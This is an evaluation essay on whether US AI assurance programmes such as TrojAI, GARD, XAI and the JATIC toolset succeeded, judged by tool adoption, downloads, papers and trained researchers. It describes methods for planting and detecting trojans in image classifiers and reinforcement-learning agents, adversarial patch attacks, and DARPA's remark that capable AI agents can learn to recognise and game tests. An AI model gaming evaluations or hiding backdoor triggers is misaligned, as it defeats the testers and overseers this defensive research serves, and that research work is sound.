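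The CDAO paid for HEART under a contract listed in IBM's *HEART-library Documentation*. Its number is almost consecutive with that of the armory-library contract, which suggests that both were awarded in the same round.

Piwheels' *heart-library* lists 12 releases of HEART between April 2024 and 8 July 2025, when version 0.7.0 came out. IBM still labelled HEART's documentation 0.7.0 a year later. Both HEART and armory-library run the Toolbox's code, so the security flaw in Toolbox versions up to 1.20.1 could also affect their users.

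### XAITK at Kitware

XAITK changed the least because Kitware, which had helped develop it for DARPA, also brought it into JATIC. A one-year project to create a first version of the toolkit came between the DARPA programme and JATIC.

Kitware considered rewriting the XAITK library to follow MAITE directly, but that would have required changes to another library that XAITK depends on and would have broken existing programs that used XAITK. Kitware instead wrote a wrapper that makes a MAITE model look like one of XAITK's own, so existing programs kept working and the saliency methods did not have to change.

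JATIC adopted only part of what DARPA's teams had contributed to XAITK. The CDAO's slides describe the toolkit only as a way to produce saliency maps. They mention white-box methods, although the library had only black-box methods in 2023.

Kitware added interactive demonstrations that need little programming. It also began to combine XAITK with its Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates changes in image quality that a real sensor might cause. NRTK came from work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, not from the AI assurance programmes. In November 2024 Kitware announced a one-year award of $2.2 million to develop and maintain both toolkits for JATIC. The CDAO was now paying for some of the upkeep of XAITK, which began as DARPA-funded research.

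The wrapper is a separate package called xaitk-jatic. The newest version listed in June 2026 was 0.8.1. Kitware's undated release notes, *0.8.1*, describe it as an update to support MAITE 0.9.2.

### A test of an aerial-image detector

IBM's *Drone Object Detection (DoD) Tutorial* teaches HEART through the story of Amelia, a fictional test engineer who discovers it on JATIC's website. She prepares an object detector that works on drone images, attacks it and then tries to defend it. A fuller test could combine HEART with the other JATIC tools. Suppose an engineer has aerial photographs containing 200 vehicles and wants to know how reliably a detector finds them. All the results below are invented.

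1. **Preparation.** The engineer makes the photographs available as a MAITE dataset. Each comes with the correct position of every vehicle and information such as the drone's altitude. The engineer also wraps the detector as a MAITE model.
2. **Normal performance.** The detector finds 170 of the 200 vehicles, or 85 per cent. The engineer can use the altitude records to see whether it mostly misses vehicles photographed from high up.
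3. **Poor image quality.** NRTK blurs the photographs as a moving camera might. It does this as a MAITE augmentation, an arrangement that Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes, so the engineer can use the same detector and metric. The detector now finds 150 vehicles, or 75 per cent.
4. **Attack.** HEART puts its own wrapper around the detector, which IBM calls an "estimator". It designs a patch that hides vehicles and adds it to the original photographs. The detector finds only 60, or 30 per cent.
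5. **Defence.** The engineer compresses the attacked photographs as JPEG files before the detector sees them, which removes some fine detail. The detector finds 90 vehicles, or 45 per cent. On photographs without the patch, compression lowers the result from 170 to 164.
6. **Explanation.** XAITK draws saliency maps for some of the vehicles. If the maps show that the detector relies heavily on the shape of the windscreen, the engineer might collect more training images in which trees or shadows hide the windscreen.

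Armory-library could organise the normal, attack and defence stages and record their results. On GARD's Defense Figure of Merit, the defence would score (45 − 30) / (85 − 30) = 0.27, just below the target DARPA had set for the programme's first phase.

Even that score could be too favourable, so the engineer should also try an adaptive attack, with a patch designed to survive compression. The patch exists only in the digital image, and MITRE's APRICOT photographs suggest a printed one might do much less damage, particularly if small. The engineer would need a flight test to find out.

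In this example, the common interface lets the engineer run the same photographs and detector through tools from two companies and trace a change in the score to one change in the test. The software cannot decide which attacks are plausible or what score is acceptable, so the engineer still has to make those judgements.

### How far the evidence of adoption goes

All three tools reached the third of the five levels of evidence, inclusion in another product:

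| Level | Armory | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and HEART | XAITK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named recipient | Two Six Technologies produced a version for JATIC | The CDAO paid IBM for HEART | Kitware names JATIC as the recipient |
| Delivery | The JATIC version was on the programme's server in 2023 | The CDAO listed the Toolbox among its tools in February 2024 | The CDAO listed XAITK among its tools in February 2024 |
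| Inclusion in another product | It is part of JATIC's set of tools | It is part of JATIC's set, and armory-library runs the Toolbox's attacks | It is part of JATIC's set, and armory-library lists it as a dependency |

The evidence that the tools were delivered is fairly strong, although it comes from the developers and the CDAO, which all had an interest in presenting the work as useful. It includes contracts, software that anyone can download and the CDAO's own list, and it is more specific than Turek's statement that "some" of GARD's tools had gone to the office.

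The evidence does not reach the fourth level, use in a named test. The developers' documents describe demonstrations and features, and IBM's drone case is fictional. The CDAO's slides state that its staff had supported tests for various AI programmes, but do not name the programmes or link any of the three tools to a result. Without a named test, the evidence cannot establish the fifth level either, a decision that changed because of such a test.

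Kitware's announcement suggests that wide use of the tools was still a goal in late 2024. Kitware described the next year's work as helping JATIC move the tools into "more operational environments" and increase adoption across the Pentagon. This is unsurprising for GARD's tools, because that programme's last budgeted year had ended only weeks earlier, but more surprising for XAI's, because XAI had finished in 2021. Some military testers may already have been using the tools.

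By then the tools had "transitioned" under the Congressional Research Service's broader definition, because an outside organisation was developing and distributing them. GAO's narrower definition is harder to apply, because the CDAO's slides show JATIC between researchers and the offices that buy military equipment.

### JATIC and the renamed office

The CDAO's website still listed JATIC in two places in July 2026. *Analytic Tools* described it as software that military programmes, laboratories, companies and universities can use to test how robust, explainable and competent their models are. *Pathway to AI Readiness* recommended it to organisations preparing to use AI.

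JATIC had also set standards for its tools by then. Kitware's *v1.0.4*, the notes for an undated NRTK release that was online that month, reports that the software met the first level of JATIC's maturity standards. Among other changes, Kitware had filled gaps in the documentation on hardware requirements and labelled the tests that cover required features. Such standards make it more likely that new users can install and run a tool, but they do not measure how many people use it.

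Kitware's one-year award is a poor guide to JATIC's present budget because it covered only one contractor and would have run out around November 2025 unless the CDAO extended it.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved its website to a new address. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption. The change followed a September executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language.

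The redesigned website gives less information about the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found on 24 November that its leadership page listed only two officials and that basic details about the office's priorities and structure were gone. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the office's best-known AI programme. Neither Vincent nor Newsroom America mentions JATIC, so the general promise that programmes would continue is weak evidence that JATIC will.

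People can still follow the tools' code, because IBM, Kitware and Two Six Technologies publish it outside the Pentagon's website. They can see whether a company has released a new version or added support for a new edition of MAITE. To find out which military offices use the software, they would need records from JATIC or its users, and it is now harder to tell from the office's website whom to ask.

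## Use in academic research and the careers of those trained

Universities publish much of what they do, so their use of a tool should be easier to trace than the Navy's. The usual measures are citations, downloads, competition entries, and papers whose authors used the tool or dataset.

### What each measure can miss

An author may cite a work without having used it. *DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) tested a detector on TrojAI's models and credited them by citing a 2020 paper on the programme's software for planting trojans. A count of citations to that paper would mix people who used the models, people who used the software and people who only mentioned the programme. Other uses leave no citation. For example, a lecturer could teach with Neural Network Calculator, an interactive visualisation that NIST lists among TrojAI's resources, without anyone citing it.

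A package's download count is an unreliable measure of how many people use it. A package with 10,000 downloads a month could have 10,000 users, or the downloads could come from just 50 projects whose automated build systems each install it 200 times. A build system assembles and tests software whenever a programmer changes the code, and it often installs every package afresh. A count can also be too low. If a university downloads a package once and gives copies to 300 students, the count rises by one.

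Some repositories also publish how many network addresses the downloads came from. Bioconductor's *Download stats for software package adverSCarial* (2026), which covers a package unrelated to these programmes, shows 365 downloads from 292 addresses in July and 2,938 from 1,623 in August. The address count is a closer approximation of the number of users than the download count, though a whole campus can share one address and a cloud service may use many.

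Competition entries show that somebody made a method work on a set task. But teams in TrojAI could enter repeatedly, so a few teams could produce hundreds of entries, and the count excludes people who used the public models without competing. In the verification competition, NNV's entries show that its developers still maintain it, but not that others use it.

The best evidence of academic use is a paper that reports results from using the tool or dataset. Finding such papers takes work, because someone has to read each one and check whether the programme paid its authors. Even a careful search will miss use in teaching, unpublished experiments and most work inside companies.

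### Downloads of the Toolbox and XAITK

IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and GARD helped to extend it. The websites Ecosyste.ms (*Package Usage*), ClickPy and PePy give dated figures for its installations from the main Python repository. Anaconda counts installations through conda, a separate system popular with scientists. Depscope has a figure for XAITK's saliency library.

| Date of the count | Software | Counter | Downloads |
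|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | Toolbox | Ecosyste.ms | 29,902 in a month |
| May 2025 | Toolbox | ClickPy | About 33,000 in a month, 1.5 million in all |
| Mid-2025 or earlier | Toolbox, through conda | Anaconda | 69,548 in all |
| May 2026 | XAITK's saliency library | depscope | 377 in a week |
| June 2026 | Toolbox | PePy | 27,716 in a month, 1.9 million in all |

The Toolbox had about 30,000 downloads a month in all three monthly counts. Total downloads rose by about 400,000 over 13 months, or 31,000 a month, which is consistent with those counts. Its GitHub stars, which users give to software that interests them, rose from about 5,200 to 6,000 over the same period, but monthly downloads did not grow.

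These figures don't show how many people use the Toolbox, because PePy's count includes automated builds. Installing HEART or armory-library usually downloads the Toolbox too, so some of the downloads may come from the Pentagon's testing tools rather than from universities.

Ecosyste.ms found only one package and five public code repositories that depended on the Toolbox. These counts are surely too low, since many researchers install a package without recording it in a form that a website can detect. One of the five repositories contains research code for detecting adversarial attacks and requires version 0.9.0 of the Toolbox. IBM released that version before GARD's work was due to begin, so this use cannot be credited to GARD.

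ClickPy's count of people who had proposed changes to the Toolbox's code, 138 by May 2025, is more informative. Some were probably IBM staff, but anyone who proposes a change has at least read part of the code, unlike an automated build system.

The XAITK library is downloaded 377 times a week, or about 1,600 times a month, which is roughly 6 per cent of the Toolbox's figure. The comparison is unfair to XAI in that it leaves out people who read the programme's reports or copied code from its archive.

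### Papers by TrojAI's own teams

Package counters do not cover TrojAI's models, which are data files, so the evidence of their use is mostly in papers. An appendix to the final report by Reese and colleagues lists 127 works by the research and testing teams. Three were unpublished. The rest are dated as follows:

| Year | Works |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 20 |
| 2022 | 24 |
| 2023 | 35 |
| 2024 | 35 |
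| 2025 | 5 |

Only 71 of the 127 titles mention trojans, backdoors or poisoning. Many of the others are on general subjects such as recurrent neural networks, ways to shrink a model, or recovering source code from compiled programs. Some of this work may have helped with detection, but the total of 127 overstates the number of papers about trojans.

Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, gave SIGNAL Media a higher total of "a bit more than 150 publications". The appendix is incomplete. For example, it omits *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), by Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, who worked for two of the testing partners, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST.

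The programme funded all these works, so a researcher has to exclude them to find out whether the datasets spread further. Funded work can be hard to identify. Vartak, Hossain and Oates used 752 public models from TrojAI's first round. The final report names Vartak and Oates as performers, and their paper is the last item in the appendix, but IARPA's page for the programme does not list their university, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, among its organisations.

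*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) is a similar case. It describes a method tested on TrojAI's language models from April 2024, and co-author Rauf Izmailov belonged to the team led by Peraton. A search for recent papers that used TrojAI's models would find both studies, but neither is evidence of outside use.

In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, Reese invited outside researchers to test their own detectors. According to the final report, outside engagement was lower than hoped, but Reese had earlier told SIGNAL Media that much of the data "really seems to be a standard" for research on poisoning attacks. Both statements could be true if outsiders used the models in their own papers but seldom entered the competition. Reese gave no count of either group.

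### An outside study that used TrojAI's models

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a clear case of outside use. The researchers worked at universities in Switzerland and Iran and at an institute in Okinawa, none of which was on a TrojAI team. Their detector, TRODO, is based on the idea that planting a trojan in an image classifier leaves "blind spots", where the classifier becomes confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes.

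TRODO looks for blind spots by giving the classifier pictures that it should not recognise, such as heavily distorted photographs. A classifier with ten classes should give each class a probability of about 0.1 for such a picture. TRODO then alters the picture slightly to raise the highest probability as far as possible, using projected gradient descent, the attack that GARD's researchers used to fool models. The highest probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 in a clean model, but from 0.1 to 0.7 in a compromised one. TRODO averages the increase over many pictures and flags the model if the average is unusually high compared with results from a clean model.

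Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO and seven earlier methods on the image classifiers from six of TrojAI's rounds. The strongest rival was K-Arm, which came from TrojAI's own performers. The times are averages for one classifier:

| Round | TRODO's accuracy | TRODO's time | K-Arm's accuracy | K-Arm's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 152 seconds | 91.3% | 262 seconds |
| 1 | 85.7% | 194 seconds | 90.0% | 284 seconds |
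| 2 | 78.1% | 107 seconds | 76.0% | 1,743 seconds |
| 3 | 77.2% | 122 seconds | 79.0% | 1,634 seconds |
| 4 | 82.8% | 118 seconds | 82.0% | 1,581 seconds |
| 11 | 61.3% | 984 seconds | No result | No result |

Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that TRODO beats earlier methods by a large margin in both accuracy and speed. On TrojAI's models, TRODO was faster than K-Arm, and more than ten times as fast in three rounds. But K-Arm was more accurate in three of the five rounds where it had results, and TRODO led by about two points or less in the other two.

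The eleventh round was much harder. About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, so guessing would be right about half the time, and TRODO's 61.3 per cent is only modestly better. On models that Mirzaei and colleagues had trained themselves, TRODO averaged 90.7 per cent in the main test. Readers would have had a much more favourable impression of the method if the researchers had used only their own models. A public dataset can provide this kind of check even after the people who built it have moved on to other work.

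### A less certain case at the Alan Turing Institute

Reese's own example of outside use was a talk at the Black Hat security conference by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Reese said the work relied on TrojAI's data. The talk was probably the one by Vasilios Mavroudis of the institute and Jamie Gawith of the University of Bath, which On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) previewed. Their talk was about trojans in AI agents that learn to act by trial and error.

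*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, from Bentham's Gaze, describes related experiments with an agent that plays the video game Breakout. An existing defence removed anything unusual from what the agent saw, so it could filter out an obvious trigger in the corner of the screen. The researchers therefore designed a trigger that looked like a normal part of the game, a missing tile in the wall of bricks, to see whether the defence would still work.

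The researchers designed the trigger in these experiments themselves, so the link to TrojAI's data depends mainly on Reese's statement. Even if they used the data elsewhere, TrojAI should not get credit for the whole project. Ecosyste.ms lists their public code as Neural Watchdog, and checking which models and data it loads could settle whether they used TrojAI's data.

Ashcraft and colleagues, working inside the programme, studied the same kind of trigger. In 2025 they built trojans for agents in four simulated environments, with triggers that can occur naturally in what the agent sees. Groups inside and outside TrojAI therefore worked on the same problem within about a year of each other, although this does not show which group influenced the other.

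### How an Explainable AI team used TrojAI's models

The two American agencies also reused each other's work. A Carnegie Mellon University team, one of eleven in DARPA's Explainable AI programme, built a tool to help people decide whether an image classifier contains a trojan, and applied it to TrojAI's models. Turek describes this as a collaboration between the programmes.

The user first makes adversarial examples for the suspect classifier. If the classifier has a trojan, these altered pictures often contain colours or shapes that resemble the trigger. The user copies a colour or crops out a patch, adds it to other pictures and checks whether the classifier now gets them wrong. If it reliably does, the user has found a working trigger, though it may not be exactly the one the attacker planted.

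*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) argues that people other than the original attacker can exploit a trojan, contrary to what researchers had assumed. Someone who has never seen the trigger can construct a substitute, so a buyer has to worry about more people than whoever tampered with the model.

In a 15-person study, participants answered correctly 89 per cent of the time with the tool and 52 per cent with saliency maps. If about half the classifiers had trojans, as in TrojAI's own sets, 52 per cent is close to guessing. Fifteen people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. The result suggests that saliency maps, the part of XAI's work that Kitware has maintained most actively, were a poor choice for this task.

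According to Turek's slides, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. The slides recommend using automated systems to pick out suspicious models for people to examine. TrojAI's competition was only for automatic detectors, so a count of its entries would miss this use of the data, which is one of the most interesting.

The Carnegie Mellon team probably benefited most from the large supply of ready-made models. Training its own, with and without trojans, would have been expensive and distracted the team from its research on explanations.

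### The people the programmes trained

It is harder to trace people than software. The University of York at least published a total for its training, but neither XAI's retrospective nor the appendix to TrojAI's final report attempts a census of trainees. Reese and colleagues warn that their appendix may leave out doctoral dissertations by students who worked on TrojAI, so it cannot even give the number of doctorates. The evidence is therefore mostly about individuals:

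- **Vardhan** worked in Vanderbilt University's Assured Autonomy team in 2019 and 2020. Vardhan, in *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, describes research on finding rare failures and on detecting inputs unlike the training data. It led to two papers with Janos Sztipanovits, the professor in charge, which came out in 2021 and 2022.
- **Chace Ashcraft** helped write the 2020 paper on TrojAI's software. Five years later, Ashcraft was still at the Applied Physics Laboratory and still working on trojans.
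- **Yunyan Wang** trained as a neuroscientist and joined a consultancy, Quantitative Scientific Solutions, in 2018. As a contractor to DARPA, Wang gave technical support to both XAI and GARD.
- **Matt Turek** led a computer-vision team at Kitware, which helped to develop XAITK, before joining DARPA in July 2018 and becoming XAI's second manager.

Turek was an established researcher before XAI, so Turek's career shows how people carry knowledge between companies and agencies but is little evidence about training. The same is true of David Gunning, XAI's first manager, who had three spells at DARPA and worked in between for Facebook's AI group and for PARC, which led one of XAI's teams. Ashcraft's career is better evidence that TrojAI helped keep someone in the field, though the laboratory might have paid for similar work anyway.

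A programme can also influence students it never paid. *Adversarial backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a Cardiff University doctoral thesis by Vyas (2025), who is also listed first on the paper behind Neural Watchdog. If Reese is right about the Turing Institute's use of TrojAI's data, the programme may have contributed to Vyas's training, although a list of TrojAI's staff would not include such a student.

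Individual cases also give too favourable a picture of what the training contributed to the field. Researchers who stay in the field have more reason to mention a DARPA programme on their web pages than those who leave to work in advertising or finance, so the people whose training was most useful to the field are the easiest to find.

### How to study a research community

Scholars have studied DARPA's effect on research communities, though not for these programmes. Erica Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, used interviews and documents to examine how managers in DARPA's microelectronics office worked. Fuchs found that the managers looked for promising ideas among researchers who had little contact with one another, funded several of them to work on related problems, and held workshops where the researchers had to share early results. DARPA's support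 also made other funders and companies more willing to back the work.

Download counts would not show any of this. For example, two teams might start working together after meeting at a TrojAI workshop and never use the programme's software again. Interviews can uncover such connections, but they rely on memory, and participants may give a successful programme too much credit. Interviews are also a poor way to estimate the size of an effect.

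In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue that agencies that copy DARPA are distinguished by their flexible organisation and the freedom they give managers to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. This freedom makes the results harder to measure. A good manager picks researchers who would probably have done well without the money, so their later success is partly due to the manager's judgement and not to the programme.

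A proper study of how the programme affected research and careers would start with a list of everyone it paid, including students, with their roles and dates. It would also need their publications and co-authors from before, during and after the programme, their jobs at fixed intervals, perhaps five and ten years later, and a comparison group, such as people from teams whose proposals narrowly missed funding.

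Suppose a programme paid 60 students, and 24 of them (40 per cent) still work on AI assurance five years later. In a comparison group of 60 students from unsuccessful teams, 15 (25 per cent) do. The programme might have kept about nine extra people in the field (24 − 15), not 24. Even nine could be too high if the manager chose the stronger teams.

Funding agencies already have much of this information in their contracts and rejected proposals, although privacy rules may limit what they can publish. For TrojAI, outsiders could start with the 124 published works in the appendix and check which authors had written together before 2020.

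## Whether tools and trained people count as success

People could disagree about whether a programme had succeeded even with a complete record of downloads, papers and careers. The evidence does not show that any of the four American programmes fully reached its announced goal, but their managers and researchers regard the tools, data and expertise as real achievements, and they have some good arguments for that view.

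### The case for counting them

DARPA asked for XAI's toolkit and GARD's library of attacks and defences before any research began, so performers who delivered them did part of what the agency was paying for. DARPA has continued this practice with CLARA, a newer programme on high-assurance AI. DARPA (2026) told bidders that software and algorithms from the programme "should be open sourced".

In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, GARD's second manager, said he thought Silicon Valley had done little work on defences because most AI products of the time, such as film recommendations, could fail without hurting anyone. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a research partnership with the National Science Foundation, makes a similar economic argument that some national security problems remain "underfunded and under-explored" because solving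 them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

Companies have even less reason to pay for test data that everyone can use. Suppose a dataset would cost $3 million to build and be worth $500,000 to each of ten companies. It would be worth $5 million to them in total, but no company would build it alone, and any that did would also be helping its competitors. A government programme can pay for the dataset and publish it. The argument for government funding is weaker for software, since IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox without DARPA's money.

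DARPA also expects to miss many of its goals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, a web page on how the agency assesses proposed programmes, begins: "Generating big rewards means taking big risks." Useful tools reduce the loss when a programme misses its goal. Suppose a programme costs $50 million and reaching its goal would be worth $400 million. To be worth funding, it needs at least a 12.5 per cent chance of success (50/400). If it would leave tools worth $10 million whether or not it succeeded, the required chance falls to 10 per cent (40/400). The tools therefore justify funding a slightly riskier programme, although they would cover only a fifth of its cost.

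Four misses are not strong evidence of bad judgement either. If each programme had a one-in-five chance of reaching its goal, all four would miss about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But an agency could use this argument to excuse any number of failures unless it also said how many successes it expected. Richardson accepted in 2001 that DARPA had to balance high-risk goals against its transition rate, but did not suggest what the balance should be.

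Measuring a problem can be useful even if nobody solves it. Draper argued that governments cannot set sensible policy without knowing how vulnerable AI systems are and how much a defence reduces their accuracy, and hoped testers would use Armory to find out. Draper also admitted that theory lagged practice. Cryptographers can relate a key's length to the security it provides, but researchers had no equivalent for AI defences.

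Reese and colleagues credit TrojAI with helping to turn trojans from an academic curiosity into a recognised national security concern. They also report that some of its methods can find and fix flaws that no attacker planted. A failed attempt can show that a problem is hard, but only if the attempt was competent and the test was clear. TrojAI's failures are informative because NIST ran the detectors on hidden models. XAI's weaker results are harder to interpret because its teams never worked on the same problems.

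Finally, trained people can move on to problems that did not exist when they started. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) presents the company's work on explainable AI as preparation for testing much larger models. Kitware has an obvious reason to advertise its experience, but DARPA did give it the contract. Adapting a library of saliency methods for images to the same task would have taken a lot of new code.

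### Objections and replies

Almost any funded programme produces papers and code, so these outputs are weak evidence that a programme was good. Suppose that half of all programmes are good, and that 95 per cent of good programmes and 90 per cent of bad ones leave a toolkit. Learning that a programme left a toolkit then raises the chance that it was good only from 50 to 51 per cent. Results that bad programmes seldom achieve are more informative. If 40 per cent of good programmes and 10 per cent of bad ones have outside users three years later, finding such users raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent.

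Another objection is that praising the tools afterwards changes the standard. If strong defences would have made GARD a success, and a popular toolbox makes it a success without them, it is hard to see what would have counted as failure. But the original call included the tools, and Draper said publicly, a year before the funding ended, that the aim was a self-sustaining open-source community. Outsiders could check that aim, although it differed from developing a theory of defensible AI. Unplanned discoveries, such as TrojAI's findings on natural trojans, also deserve credit, but a reviewer should list them separately from the goals.

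Some of the tools would have existed anyway. The Toolbox and several of the tools on Assured Autonomy's portal are older than the programmes that helped pay for them. It is fair to credit a programme with the difference it made, which may be a better tool or an earlier one. Suppose engineers use a tool in 40 tests a year from 2022 to 2029, 320 in all, and a company would otherwise have released an equivalent in 2025. The programme deserves credit for the 120 tests in the first three years.

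It is difficult to find out what would have happened without the programme. Before work begins, a funder could ask outside experts which tools they would expect to exist in five years if the programme did not run. Their forecasts would often be wrong, but they would be harder to skew than recollections collected afterwards. Even if nobody else would have built a tool, the net benefit is less than the tool's full value, because the researchers would otherwise have spent their time on other work.

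Unmaintained tools decay. Draper expected IBM and Two Six Technologies to keep working on the Toolbox and Armory after 2024 and hoped they would organise the community. The prediction held up better for IBM's Toolbox, which is older than GARD and had new releases in 2025, than for Armory, whose successor had none between June 2024 and May 2026.

Even if a tool decays, people have already used it, and maintaining it is fairly cheap. Kitware's award for a year's work on two toolkits was less than a quarter of what the Pentagon had requested for GARD's last year. The objection is therefore partly an argument for funding maintenance, but it is still a good reason not to count a toolkit as a lasting result on the day its programme ends.

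Benchmarks can do harm if people trust them too much. DARPA warns on the web page for a later programme, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, that an AI system may answer differently when someone rewords a question. In its guide to AI Forge, DARPA adds that capable AI agents can learn to recognise a test and game it. TrojAI had a simpler version of the problem, since detectors with perfect scores did worse on less reliable trojans.

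But benchmarks also expose failures, as TrojAI's models did with Mirzaei and colleagues' detector. Evaluators can reduce the danger by stating exactly what a test covers. Kitware is developing "evaluation cards" that record the claims and constraints for each AI system, as a kind of contract between its developers and testers.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments could have spent the money on longer grants, on maintaining existing software or on something unrelated to AI. A fair comparison needs a specific alternative, because other projects can fail too, and spending only on maintenance would produce little that was new. Without that comparison, a useful toolkit is evidence that a programme had some value, but not that it was worth what it cost.

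### DARPA's Heilmeier questions

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if funders said in advance what would count as success. DARPA has a procedure for this. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed programme. In paraphrase, they ask for:

1. The programme's aim, explained without jargon.
2. The way people handle the problem now, and where existing methods fall short.
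3. The new idea, and the reasons to expect it to work.
4. The people who would benefit, and how much success would matter to them.
5. The things that could go wrong.
6. The price.
7. The time needed.
8. The "exams", halfway through and at the end, that will show whether the programme has succeeded.

The question about exams is the most useful for judging a finished programme. GARD set numerical targets for each phase, but DARPA has not published enough results to show whether the teams met them. XAI dropped its common exam, and Assured Autonomy's targets were only illustrative. TrojAI ran frequent exams and published the scores, although NIST later gave more weight to a different score.

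NIST's change was reasonable and shows that keeping the original exam is not always best. A funder can guard against moving the standard by publishing both scores, as NIST did, and explaining the change.

The questions also have gaps. The one about current practice asks how people do things today, not what they would be doing in five years if DARPA stayed out. No question asks who will maintain the results, or what would be worth having if the main idea failed. For AI assurance programmes, where the tools often last longer than confidence in the original approach, these omissions matter. Experts from agencies of the same type have considered whether the list needs updating, in The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*

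### Four tests for a finished programme

Richardson judged DARPA by the number of products it had passed on, the rate of transition, the quality of the products, and its other duties and circumstances. Richardson concluded that the judgement would remain somewhat subjective because an objective standard was so hard to find. The same is true here, but four tests can at least separate the claims that people tend to run together:

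- **Announced goal:** did the programme do what its funder originally said it would do?
- **Counterfactual:** what exists now, or existed earlier, because of the programme?
- **Later use:** did people keep using the results after the programme stopped paying?
- **Decisions changed:** did anyone buy, reject, delay or redesign a system because of the results?

The table applies them to the six cases.

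| Programme | Announced goal | Counterfactual | Later use | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Partly met: many techniques, but mixed benefits for users | Evidence missing | Yes: Kitware maintains the saliency library, partly with Pentagon money | Evidence missing |
| Assured Autonomy | Partly met: monitors worked in trials, but there was no general guarantee of safety | Mixed: several tools are older than the programme | Yes: NNV had a new major version in 2026 | Evidence missing |
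| GARD | Evidence missing on its own targets; the best public defences still fail often | Mixed: the Toolbox came first, but Armory was new | Yes for the Toolbox, little for Armory | Evidence missing |
| TrojAI | Partly met: no dependable detector for large language models | Probably strong for its collection of models, but no comparison exists | Yes: outside researchers published results on its models in 2025 | Evidence missing |
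| Confiance.ai | Partly met: the partners delivered tools, but evidence of cheaper development is missing | Mixed: about half of the components already existed | Yes: an association of more than 30 organisations maintains the tools | Evidence missing: Renault planned to use one tool in quality control |
| Assuring Autonomy (York) | Partly met: guidance and training, but an unclear effect on standards | Evidence missing | Too early to tell, because the same charity still pays for the work | Evidence missing |

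Adding up the results for each programme would be a mistake, because a tool can be valuable either for being widely used or for being hard to replace. The Toolbox has far more known users than TrojAI's models, but it would have existed without GARD. TrojAI's models would be much harder to replace, because someone would have to train thousands of them and keep a reliable record of which ones had trojans.

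The last column has the weakest evidence, partly because armed forces and companies keep the decisions that tools affect private. But a funder cannot treat that secrecy as evidence of this kind of success. A year or two after an office or company takes a tool, the funder could ask it to report one decision the tool affected, or to say that there was none.

### What the successor programmes inherited

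DARPA has continued to fund research on the same broad problems. If a problem still needs a new programme, the earlier one did not solve it. But the new programme may start with better tools, or with people who already know which ideas fail. A successor's existence does not show that the earlier programme left anything useful, because an agency might renew a subject out of habit. The useful evidence is what the new programme takes from the old one and whether that helps.

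#### ANSR

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which software works from explicit rules and concepts. DARPA announced the programme's research teams in September 2023, in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), DARPA hypothesises that such systems will handle unfamiliar situations better and provide evidence for assurance while they operate. ANSR tries to make the AI itself easier to assure, whereas Assured Autonomy built tools to check and guard learned components.

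ANSR drew more clearly on people from earlier programmes than on their software. SRI International had worked on both XAI and TrojAI, and *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, published by SRI, gives the company's share of ANSR as $5.4 million. According to ClearanceJobs (2024), ANSR's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, was also explaining GARD to the press that year.

ANSR's budget rose from $9.6 million in fiscal 2023 to $19 million in 2025, but the Pentagon planned only $4 million for 2026. Forecast International attributes the drop to a reorganisation of the budget and, probably, to the programme nearing completion. The total of $46.6 million reflects the effort put into the programme and isn't evidence that its hypothesis was right.

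#### AIQ

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) is more ambitious. DARPA wants mathematical methods that can guarantee what a generative AI system can do, when it will fail and why. DARPA states in its call for proposals that such methods "do not currently exist". Assured Autonomy's tools do produce proofs, but each one covers only one precise property of one network over a stated range of inputs. Nobody can write down such a property for everything a language model might be asked to do.

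Some AIQ teams develop theories that predict how large models will perform. Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test those predictions on full-scale models and is building a toolkit called MAGNET to do so. AIQ therefore keeps the older programmes' separation between the people who develop methods and those who test them. It also works with NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* presents MAGNET and XAITK as part of ten years of work for DARPA and the CDAO. Kitware was still developing MAGNET when it wrote that undated page, so AIQ has so far inherited mainly experience in running tests from the older programmes.

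#### AI Forge

AI Forge revisits the subjects of XAI and GARD. In its 2026 guide, DARPA writes that interpretability methods "do not currently scale" and warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful to the model. XAI's researchers had already run into milder versions of both problems. But the guide deals with AI agents that plan and use tools over many steps, so part of the problem is new, and XAI could not have solved that part in 2021.

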